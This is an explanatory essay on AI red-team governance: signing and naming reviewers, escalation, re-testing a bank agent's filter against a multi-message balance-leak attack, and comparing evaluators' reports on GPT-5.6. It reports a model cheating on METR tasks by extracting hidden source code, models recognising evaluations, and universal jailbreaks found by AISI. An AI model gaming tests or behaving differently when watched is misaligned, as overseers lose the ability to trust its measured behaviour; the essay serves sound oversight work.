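- An early search for deception missed attackers that had faked the results of their own commands. A later search aimed at this behaviour led the investigators to at least 96 cases.

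According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they said they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI agents.

The investigators could still test parts of the analysis. To check how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for whoever wrote them. The agent found the exact action behind 93 and, the investigators believed, identified who wrote six more. In an earlier test, using a first set of about 285 transcripts, they had traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. They reported this limitation in their draft, which led OpenAI to repeat the test with a larger sample, estimate that the set covered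 roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and invite them back to work with a fuller set.

The final report had other limits. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

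The three could reasonably sign because they said which parts they had not checked. Readers can trust the test of completeness more than the table of the attackers' motives, which an AI agent compiled and the investigators had no time to inspect closely. Readers know whom to ask about both because the three are named, but the names do not mean that a person read the evidence.

The bank's reviewer should be equally specific. He could write above his signature, "I repeated the attack 30 times. I read all 670 flagged transcripts and 500 of the other 9,330. Only the automated judge checked the rest."

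### Who decides when the two sides disagree

The reviewer controls the written record of the finding, while the risk owner decides how the bank responds. The risk owner may launch the agent despite a high rating if she signs to accept the risk, but she may not have the rating lowered to make that decision look easier. If she agrees to wait three months for better account software, her entry should give her reason, the date her acceptance expires, and what the bank will do in the meantime, such as switching off balance enquiries.

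The red team also needs a way to challenge her decision. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of escalation for embedded assessments:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings and is formally accountable for the developer's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.
3. Particularly serious concerns go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to deal with them. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to come later, as embedded assessments mature.

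Each level has a weakness. A senior employee can act the same day, but may also want the product to launch. Directors are further from the product, though they may depend on managers for their information. A government body can be independent of both, but may have no power over the risk. At the bank, the red team could appeal to the board's risk committee whenever the risk owner accepts a high-severity risk or misses a repair deadline. If the committee did nothing and customers were losing money, the red team would next go to the bank's regulator.

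Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, a plan for adopting them, and regular progress reports. Otherwise, a company could receive the recommendations and change nothing.

Anthropic's framework gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the framework as rewritten in early 2026, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. An independent third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges the report to be "significantly redacted". GovAI describes the "highly capable" condition as a very high bar.

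In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid the difficult ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still has a section on external review that covers the selection of reviewers, their access and what they should assess.

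OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on the company's own staff. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations to OpenAI's "Leadership". Management makes the final decision, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI also promises independent third-party evaluation, but only "when available and feasible".

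None of these provisions lets an outside reviewer block a release. That is defensible, because a reviewer who could stop a launch would be making a business decision without being accountable for the consequences. But an identifiable person should then be accountable for overruling the reviewer, and "Leadership" could mean several people. If OpenAI's managers rejected the advisory group's recommendation, an outsider would want to know who made the decision and what reason they gave.

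### Testing the repair

The safety team changes the filter to read whole conversations, then keeps adjusting and retesting it until the four messages stop working. The team should not close the finding on that basis, because it tuned the filter to those messages.

A tester who took no part in the repair sends the original messages and some new variants, such as a request spread over seven messages or one from a supposed executor of the will. If the attack still worked 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 59 independent attempts all failing would be just under 5 per cent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). So 59 failures in a row are fairly good evidence that the remaining success rate is below 5 per cent. For similar evidence that it is below 1 per cent, she would need 299. These figures apply only to the mixture of attacks she tried, and a thief might try a different one.

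She also has to check what the repair has broken. Suppose 40 volunteers play recently bereaved relatives with ordinary questions about closing an account, and the new filter blocks eight of them. The safety team may think the added security justifies this, but the head of complaints probably won't. The risk owner decides, and she accepts responsibility in writing for the blocked customers as well as for any remaining leak.

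After that, the bank should rerun the same attacks whenever it changes the model or the filter, since an update could undo the repair. If any attempt gets a balance, the reviewer reopens the finding and returns it to the risk owner.

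## Whether naming reviewers improves their work, and when to withhold names

The bank's reviewer wrote down exactly what he had checked and signed with his own name. He could have signed only in his firm's name, as METR did in its 2025 review for Anthropic. People who prefer a personal name argue that a reviewer takes more care over a report that others can trace to him, and that he is harder to talk out of a high severity rating because he will get the blame if he gives way and customers lose money.

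The best evidence comes from studies of company auditors and of scientists who review papers for medical journals. None of them involved an AI red team, and they tested the claim about care far more thoroughly than the claim about pressure.

### Auditors who give their names

Britain has required the engagement partner, the accountant in charge of a company's audit, to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and also compared them with matched companies in the United States and the rest of Europe.

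Several signs of audit quality improved in the first year. Abnormal accruals fell, meaning that less of a company's reported profit rested on accounting estimates that its business couldn't explain. Fewer companies met a profit threshold that might have tempted them to adjust their figures. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts, and they also charged more.

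The American rule, which took effect on January 31, 2017, requires less. The partner still signs in the firm's name, and the firm names the partner on a separate form up to 35 days after the report reaches the financial regulator. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found that several measures of quality were better in the first year of the rule than in the year before. To test whether the rule was the cause, they looked at two groups of companies it should not have affected. One group had already named its audit partners in annual meeting materials, and the other had received its audit reports shortly before the rule took effect.

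Eight of nine aspects of quality showed no significant change relative to those groups. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Fees rose by about 4 per cent compared with the first group, but not significantly compared with the second. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) had reported a significant rise in quality under the same rule, but it compared audits before and after the rule without such groups. An AI developer that starts naming reviewers could easily make the same mistake if their reports improve the next year, because better testing software may be the reason.

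A study can also miss an effect because its sample is too small, so the range of effects consistent with the American data is more informative than the lack of significance. In one comparison, that range was −0.019 to +0.014 for abnormal accruals, where a negative number means better auditing. The British estimate was −0.041. The American rule may have helped a little, but it probably did much less than the British one appeared to do.

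### Why the British result stands out

Studies in two other countries help to narrow down the reasons.

| Country | How readers can identify the partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Signature on the report | Better on several measures; higher fees |
| Netherlands | Signature on the report | No substantial change in quality |
| United States | Name on a separate form | No significant change on eight of nine measures |
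| Canada | Permit number, separate form or name in the report, depending on the auditor and year | 3 of 32 results significant, all of them improvements |

Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the American format might be too weak because it leaves out the psychological effect of signing. But Dutch partners also sign their reports, and Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, found no substantial change there. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, tested all three formats over ten years in Canada. Three of their 32 tests were significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, which is very little, since one or two would be expected by luck alone.

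Cunningham and colleagues also suggested that American partners were already careful because they feared inspectors and lawsuits. Britain does not allow class actions, so its partners had less to fear from the courts and perhaps more room to improve. The Canadian results count against this explanation too, because regulation is less strict in Canada than in the United States, yet naming partners still had little effect there.

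A third possibility is that something other than the signature caused the improvement. Bédard and colleagues pointed out that the British rule arrived with other changes in company law and around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. The foreign companies in the British study also went through the crisis, but the changes in British law didn't apply to them.

*The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) describes a laboratory audit market in which disclosing the auditor's name reduced misreporting, and adding a signature reduced it further. The effect came from participants who were more sensitive to social norms. AI reviewers may resemble the participants in that few of them face the inspections and lawsuits that already restrain American audit partners. Naming could therefore do more for AI testing than it did for American audits, but the Canadian study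 is a reason not to count on it.

### Signed reviews at medical journals

Before publishing a paper, a journal asks other scientists to criticise it, usually without telling the author who they are. Editors can choose at random which reviewers must give their names, so journals provide cleaner evidence of how naming affects reviews than audits do.

The trial that most resembles a red-team review was published in 1998. Researchers took a paper already accepted for publication, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, asking some of them to sign their reviews. Signing made no significant difference to the quality of the reviews. However, only about half of the reviewers in the groups that tested signing produced a report the researchers could analyse, so they could have missed a small effect.

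In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) reported a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). The journal sent each paper to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be identified to the author. The average quality of the two groups' reviews differed by only 0.03 on a five-point scale. The groups also made similar recommendations and took about the same time. But reviewers were significantly more likely to decline to review if they had to give their names.

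A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, published in 2000, was more favourable. Of 322 reviewers, 245 agreed to take part, and the journal assigned each of their reviews at random to be signed or anonymous:

| | Signed | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.14 |
| Courtesy, out of 5 | 4.51 | 4.27 |
| Time spent | 2.05 hours | 1.65 hours |
| Recommended rejection | 18% | 33% |

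The gain in quality was about half the 0.4 points that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor. Reviewers who refused to take part wrote worse reviews, averaging 2.78, so a journal that insists on names may lose some of its weaker reviewers. That comparison was not randomized, though, and the participants knew they were in a study.

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled the randomised trials of open review, in which reviewers know that others will learn their names. Review quality rose by 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen signed review would score higher than a randomly chosen anonymous one about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. They found no clear effect on the time reviewers spent.

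The effect on recommendations was larger. Naming reviewers cut the odds of a recommendation to reject by 44 per cent, with a plausible range from 6 to 67 per cent. If anonymous reviewers would reject 30 per cent of papers, named ones would reject about 19 per cent. Nobody in these trials knew which papers deserved rejection, so the named reviewers may have been fairer or just more polite. Politeness would be a problem for a bank, because a reviewer who understates a flaw's severity can delay its repair.

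Bruce and colleagues also found that adding a reviewer with statistical training improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. One figure measures papers and the other measures reviews, so they aren't strictly comparable. But a bank with money for only one improvement would probably do better to hire a reviewer who knows about attacks spread over several messages than to persuade its current reviewer to sign.

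Most later evidence is similar. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on openness, describes the measured effects of naming reviewers on review quality as generally neutral to positive. One study it covers found that signed reviews were 15 per cent longer at a publisher where signing is optional, but diligent reviewers may simply be more willing to sign. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2015) found that reviews were about 5 per cent better at a journal that named its reviewers than at a similar one that did not. The two journals cover different subjects, so naming may not explain the gap.

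### Who can use the name

Auditors in Britain became stricter when they were named, while journal reviewers became milder. A likely reason is that auditors fear how investors and regulators will react if they miss a false figure, while reviewers fear that an author they criticise may later review their own work.

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people who know what their audience thinks tend to drift towards its view, and that people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. People think most carefully if they learn in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose opinion they don't know.

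More accountability can also make people defensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies in which auditors under greater pressure made more cautious judgements and carried out more checks, which raised costs without necessarily making the audit more effective. At the bank, a nervous reviewer might rate all twelve findings "high" because nobody will blame him for caution. The risk owner then can't tell from the ratings which to fix first.

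A reviewer has a reason to be lenient if only the safety team knows his name and that team helps decide whether his firm gets another contract. If the bank's regulator knows his name too, he also has to think about what happens if he misses something. The bank can improve the review further by telling him before he starts that he will have to explain his method to the regulator, and by withholding the safety team's severity ratings until he has recorded his own.

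Naming a reviewer can make him more careful but less candid. For example, an anonymous reviewer might recognise 80 per cent of serious findings and rate 95 per cent of those correctly, so he recognises and correctly rates 76 per cent of all serious findings. With his name on the report, he might work harder and recognise 84 per cent, but soften more of his ratings and rate only 88 per cent of those findings correctly. The total would then fall to about 74 per cent.

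### The case for using only well-known experts

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes the strongest case for public names. The company evaluates how AI models answer questions about politics and breaking news, and uses no anonymous raters. Its experts have spent decades building public reputations, which Forum AI argues makes them harder to pressure or quietly win over. A former policymaker who called a slanted answer balanced would have to defend that judgement to people who know the subject.

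The argument is plausible for questions like these. Readers can't easily check whether an answer about nuclear negotiations represents both sides fairly, so they have to rely on the person who judged it. An expert with an established career also depends less on any one client. But Forum AI offers no measurements to support the argument, and its experts' reputations are part of what it sells.

A reviewer's reputation is less useful for the bank's four-message trick, because anyone with the transcripts and a test account can try it. The best person to find such a trick may be an unknown 24-year-old. A panel of famous people may also share more blind spots than a mixed panel, and an expert with a long public record on a question has more to lose by changing her mind.

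### When a name can do harm

A tester may get abuse from a popular product's admirers if she finds a serious fault, or from its critics if she finds nothing. Her employer can remove her contact details from the report, but strangers can still find her if she has a rare surname.

A named critic may also have trouble finding her next job. Deng, Kim and Ye, in *Audit Partner Identification*, modelled what happens when naming an audit partner also informs the labour market for auditors. In AI testing, Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of the leading developers. Many of a tester's most likely future employers are therefore companies whose models she may have to criticise. Junior staff have the most to lose, because they have no established reputation and more years of work ahead of them.

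Security is a reason to withhold some names from the public entirely. A hostile state has reason to follow, bribe or blackmail a government specialist who knows how to get past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. Publishing her name would help that state identify her, and readers of the report would gain little from it.

Naming reviewers can also put blame on the wrong person. A contractor who sent messages her manager had written might be the only person named beside a missed flaw. Accounting firms raised a similar objection to the American rule, saying that naming one partner would make a team's work look like one person's responsibility. If the report includes a record of who made each decision, readers can see that the manager chose the messages the contractor sent.

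Finally, some people will refuse to review if they are named. In *Survey on open peer review*, 67 per cent of the editors, authors and reviewers who answered thought that reviewers would be less willing to work for journals that revealed their names, and 74 per cent wanted reviewers to have a choice. Forty-four per cent expected named reviews to be better, and 35 per cent disagreed.

A few refusals would matter little if the bank had plenty of other candidates, but they matter if only three people are qualified and the bank needs two. At the psychiatry journal, 76 per cent of the reviewers approached agreed to sign. If each of the three agreed independently with that probability, the bank would fail to get two of them about 15 per cent of the time. Some reviewers never answered the journal's letter; among those who did, 88 per cent agreed, and at that rate the bank would fail about 4 per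 cent of the time.

### Graded naming

A reviewer's name can be known to some people and not others. The oversight body in this table could be a regulator, an accreditation body or anyone else who is independent of the developer and can punish a bad review.

| Who knows the name | What this keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The client only | The client can question the reviewer and check her skills | Nobody outside can check her ties or hold her to account |
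| The client and an oversight body | Somebody outside can check her ties and punish careless work | Readers have to trust the oversight body |
| The public | Readers can check her ties and compare her reports over the years | Some people refuse, and others face abuse or lose job offers |
| The public knows the lead, who vouches for an unnamed team | One person answers for the result, and junior staff are protected | Readers can't check the team's ties, and the lead may vouch for work he never saw |
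| The public knows a pseudonym, and a trusted body holds the real name | Readers can still compare her reports, and the body can trace her | The name may leak, or people in a small field may guess it |

In a trial published in 2010, the BMJ tested part of the step from private to public naming. All the reviewers signed their reviews for the authors, but the journal told some of them that the reviews might also appear on its website. EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that the possibility of publication had no important effect on the quality of reviews. It may have made fewer people willing to review and made reviewers take longer. On this evidence, the bank should not publish a reviewer's name to improve their work if it can already identify them.

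Better reasons to publish names are that customers can find out whether a reviewer used to work for the bank and can look up his earlier reports. If 5 per cent of a careful reviewer's clean reports later prove wrong, and 20 per cent of a careless reviewer's, the chance that none of ten proves wrong is about 60 per cent for the careful reviewer and 11 per cent for the careless one. Ten clean reports with no known errors are therefore useful evidence that a reviewer is careful, though some careless reviewers will have the same record.

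That record matters only if readers use it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when American audit firms filed their partners' names. But Cunningham and colleagues mention an experiment in which investors were less willing to invest in a company once they saw that its audit partner had another client that had to correct its accounts. A public list of each reviewer's reports, with later corrections, would probably help customers more than a name on a single report.

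A stable pseudonym can support the same kind of list. Quebec came close to this in December 2008, when its auditors began to put the partner's permit number in their reports instead of a name. For AI testing, the trusted body would check the reviewer's identity, skills and conflicts of interest before issuing a number. It would also publish the conditions for revealing the name, such as a court order or proof that the reviewer invented evidence. It could arrange secret re-checks of her work like those in Gujarat, since these don't require anyone else to know who she is. But a pseudonym gives weak protection in a small field. If only three people specialise in attacks spread over several messages, a report full of such attacks would help readers guess who wrote it.

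Naming only the lead suits large teams, provided he checks some of the work himself. If a team member gets a fifth of her verdicts wrong, a lead who rechecks 15 of them at random will find at least one mistake about 96 per cent of the time, but only about half the time if she gets one in twenty wrong. The report should include the number of verdicts he rechecked, and a body outside the firm should hold the full list of names.

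Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for findings. The company and an oversight body would get the full report, people settling a dispute would get the parts relevant to it, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Reviewers' names could be shared the same way, with the oversight body getting the complete list and the public getting only the lead's name.

*The present and future of peer review* distinguishes journals that publish reviews from those that name the reviewers, and a journal can do either without the other. The bank could publish every objection its reviewers raised, along with the safety team's answers, and withhold some of the reviewers' names. Readers could then judge the arguments, though they couldn't check whether an unnamed reviewer had a reason to leave something out.

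To protect harsh critics, the bank could name three reviewers and publish their severity ratings without saying who gave which. If the ratings are two "highs" and a "medium", the safety team can't tell from the report who gave the "highs". If all three are "high", the team knows how each reviewer voted, but has no reason to resent one more than the others. The oversight body should keep a record of who gave each rating so that it can spot a reviewer who is always lenient.

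The developer should not decide which names to withhold, because it could use safety as an excuse to hide a reviewer who used to work for it. The reviewer should make the request, and the oversight body should check the reason. For the bank's agent, the name of the reviewer who signs should be public, since customers rely on his conclusion and the subject is not dangerous. The operator's name can stay with the bank and the regulator unless she wants the credit. The report could then say, "One tester's name is withheld at her request. The regulator has her name and has found no conflict of interest."

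## How to judge a red-team report

Most people who rely on a red-team report were not there for the test. A customer of the bank can't read the operator's logs or ask the reviewer what he skipped, so she has to judge the work from the report alone. She can ask these ten questions, roughly in order of importance:

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer | What to assume if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
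| Who ran the tests? | The firm, the lead's name and the size of the team | "Leading outside experts" | The developer's own staff |
| Who reviewed the findings? | "The reviewer named below repeated the attack 30 times" | "We reviewed the results rigorously" | Only the testers |
| Did either help build the defences? | "One tester suggested a repair, so she did not re-test it" | "Our testers are independent" | Yes |
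| Who paid, and what other ties are there? | "The bank paid a fixed fee and buys nothing else from the firm" | "We manage conflicts of interest carefully" | The developer paid, and the testers want more work |
| What could the testers not see? | "We did not have the filter's code" | "We had extensive access" | Everything a customer can't see |
| Who could redact or block the report? | "The bank removed the messages' wording, which does not affect our conclusions" | "The bank checked the report for accuracy" | The developer approved all of it |
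| Which version did they test? | The versions of the agent and the filter, and the date customers got them | "A recent version" | An earlier one, or one with different safeguards |
| What did they try without success? | "Nine kinds of attack, 300 attempts, 120 hours" | "Extensive testing" | Very little |
| Who must act on the findings? | A named risk owner and a deadline | "The bank takes these findings seriously" | Nobody |
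| Who re-tested the repair? | "A new tester, whose 59 fresh attempts all failed" | "We have addressed all the issues" | The engineers who made it |

A reader should usually start with who the testers and reviewers were, because they supply most of what is in a report, and a reader who knows nothing about them has little reason to trust the rest. If the red team found nothing, the reader should start instead with what the testers couldn't see and what they tried, because a clean result is only as reliable as the search that produced it.

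Evasive answers mostly contain adjectives instead of the names, numbers and dates found in good ones. The last column is pessimistic because a developer that gave outsiders its code has good reason to mention it. Some omissions are innocent, though, such as withholding a tester's name for their safety.

Testers described as "external" or "third-party" may also not be independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party testing by the developer's staff, second-party testing by contractors and third-party testing by independent outsiders. The bank's security firm is a second party by this definition, although the bank would probably advertise it as a third party. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Only 3 of the 15 evaluations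 listed had no company involvement, and all three tested models from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Evaluators have already given good answers to some of the harder questions:

- **Review:** In May 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Readers now know that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public.
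- **Access:** SecureBio promises to say so in its public report if it thinks its access was insufficient.
- **Redaction:** Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from an earlier report after OpenAI's review, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.
- **Version:** When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it gave the dates of both drafts it had read. It promised an updated review if Anthropic's public text changed enough to affect its opinions.

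A model's version includes its safeguards, which can distort comparisons between models. SecureBio noted that two models refused 35 to 90 per cent of the questions in some of its biology tests. Their raw scores would make them look less knowledgeable than they are, so SecureBio corrected for refusals.

### How often developers answer

Nobody seems to have counted how many red-team reports answer all ten questions. The closest evidence concerns tests of whether a model knows enough to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting such tests. The criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

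None of the 28 criteria covers who paid for a test or who could redact the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, a Canadian government department, for an international network of institutes. Its minimum list includes conflicts of interest, but not the developer's right to redact or who must act on the findings.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

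For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion in part or in full. No report met the other seven. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described how it had tried to get the best performance out of its model, or said what results would have changed its conclusion.

Small details of a test's format can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later used a harder format in which a model had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against o1's 35. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released its report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the harder format.

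Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. All three graders had helped write STREAM, which covers question-and-answer tests but not red teaming. They thought reporting had become more detailed over time. Brundage and colleagues cited analyses that found the opposite, and noted that developers' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

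Developers are vague about who must act on findings. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the written safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the range ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Independent oversight was largely absent:

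- Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, the staff who check a company's own controls.
- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail.
- For major decisions such as pausing development, it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more than it promised. But a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards can't explain all the low scores.

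Even surveys of transparency depend on how much companies choose to contribute. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of 13 companies submitted reports about their own models. The researchers prepared the other six reports, including those on Anthropic and xAI.

### Two accounts of one model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published on July 9, 2026, includes a passage on how four outside red teams tried to get past the safeguards. METR (2026) had published its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, on June 26. The table shows how well a reader can judge the work from each account. It doesn't show which team tested better, because METR tested what the model could do rather than its safeguards.

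| Question | OpenAI on its four red teams | METR on its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests? | Four unnamed "private" organisations | METR |
| Who reviewed the findings? | OpenAI, which ran longer tests on the attacks it received | No outside reviewer mentioned |
| Did they help build the defences? | OpenAI used their findings to improve the safeguards during the test | Not relevant, since METR didn't test the defences |
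| Who paid? | No answer | METR takes no payment for evaluations, according to its website, but gets free access |
| What could they not see? | No answer, but a list of what they could see | The internal systems it would need to tell whether a model was learning to evade monitoring |
| Who could redact or block? | No answer | OpenAI, whose communications and legal team had to approve the text |
| Which version? | Safeguards that changed during the test | The final version, and one without safeguards |
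| What failed? | No answer | Its main measurement, which it did not consider robust |
| Who must act? | OpenAI, with no person named | No answer |
| Who re-tested? | No outside re-tester mentioned | Not relevant |

A reader can conclude from OpenAI's passage that the four teams had more than a month and unusually good access. They could see how the safeguards classified each attack and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. But a reader can't tell how many findings there were, how serious they were, or whether a reworded attack would still work.

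OpenAI also says the teams had worked with it on many launches, so they didn't have to start from scratch. That saves time, but testers who return for every launch may come to miss the same problems the builders miss, which is also a risk in purple teaming.

The next passage of the card is more useful. Britain's AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It found some in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate these attacks, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

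A reader of both passages should conclude that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and that a skilled team with similar access would probably find another. Criminals would need longer because they don't have that access. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that makes its safeguards look worse.

METR's report supports a narrower conclusion. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that it can complete half the time. But the model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

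| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on OpenAI's own data.

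The reader also knows that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI summarised METR's report in its system card, including the cheating and METR's doubts about the measurement, but left out the three estimates and the fact that OpenAI had approved the text. OpenAI added its own explanation, that the model may cheat because training made it more persistent. It labelled the passage as its own summary and linked to the original, so a careful reader could find what was missing.

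The gap was wider for SecureBio. OpenAI's system card reported SecureBio's tests of the model's biological knowledge, for which OpenAI switched off its biological content filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covers a test of the safeguards, carried out after the model's limited release on June 26. The model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent.

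OpenAI's paragraph on SecureBio doesn't include that figure. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of high-risk biology cases in its own test set. The two tests used different prompts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. SecureBio's result may have come too late for the card, or the safeguards may have changed between the limited and the public release. But a reader with only the card would have seen only the reassuring number, so it's worth looking for the evaluator's own report.

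### A respected name without a scope

Suppose the bank's agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the bank advertises that "the UK's AI Security Institute tested our model". That would be true, since the system card says AISI tested the model's skill at cyberattacks, its willingness to sabotage AI safety research, how easily people could monitor it, and its cyber safeguards. But none of these tests shows whether a caller can get somebody else's balance. The bank would also be using AISI's reputation to promote the model without mentioning that AISI had repeatedly broken the model's safeguards.

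A reader can check whether a claim relies on a famous reviewer's name by replacing the name with "somebody". "Somebody tested our model" is not reassuring, so the name was the only reassuring part of that claim. But "somebody sent the agent 300 messages in May and got a balance six times" is still informative.

A reviewer's name can also hide gaps in what was tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the testing of eight companies' models. It notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is good practice. Anthropic had developed some of its virology tests with SecureBio. But neither Anthropic nor outside testers evaluated chemical risk, and a reader who saw a biosecurity organisation's name could easily assume that someone had.

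### A clean result from a team that could not find much

Suppose half of all systems like the bank's agent have a serious flaw, which testers take 40 hours on average to find with the filter's code and 200 hours without it. If their chance of finding it stays the same from hour to hour, the chance of missing it after t hours is e^(−t/40) with the code and e^(−t/200) without. The table shows the chance that a system with a clean report still has the flaw.

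| | After 16 hours of testing | After 120 hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter's code | 40% | 5% |
| Without the code | 48% | 35% |

All four reports could contain the sentence "We found no serious flaws," but the strength of the evidence behind it would differ. Two days of testing from outside barely raise a reader's confidence that the flaw is absent above the 50 per cent they would have assumed without any test, while three weeks with access to the code provide strong evidence that it isn't there. The numbers are made up, and real testers eventually run out of ideas, so their last hour is usually less productive than their first.

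Research supports the concern about access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that testing only a model's outputs is insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, and cites evidence that such tests miss risks.

A clean result may also come from too few attempts. The testing firm Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol nine cyber challenges from its hardest category, and the model solved none. If the nine were a fair sample of such challenges, the true success rate could still be as high as 28 per cent (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Readers couldn't work this out from a success rate of 0 per cent alone, but OpenAI included the number of challenges in its system card.

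Unlike banks' older software, an AI model may behave well if it suspects a test. AISI found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted, but the model showed signs of recognising the evaluation in 3.2 per cent of those tests. Apollo Research's tests found such signs in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model suspects tests less often, or that its suspicions are harder to see.

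A developer can also answer all ten questions honestly about a weak test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present evaluation results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat complete documentation as evidence of rigorous testing. If the bank names everyone involved, discloses the fee and admits that the testers had 16 hours and no code, its report is complete, but the chance that the agent has the flaw is still 48 per cent.
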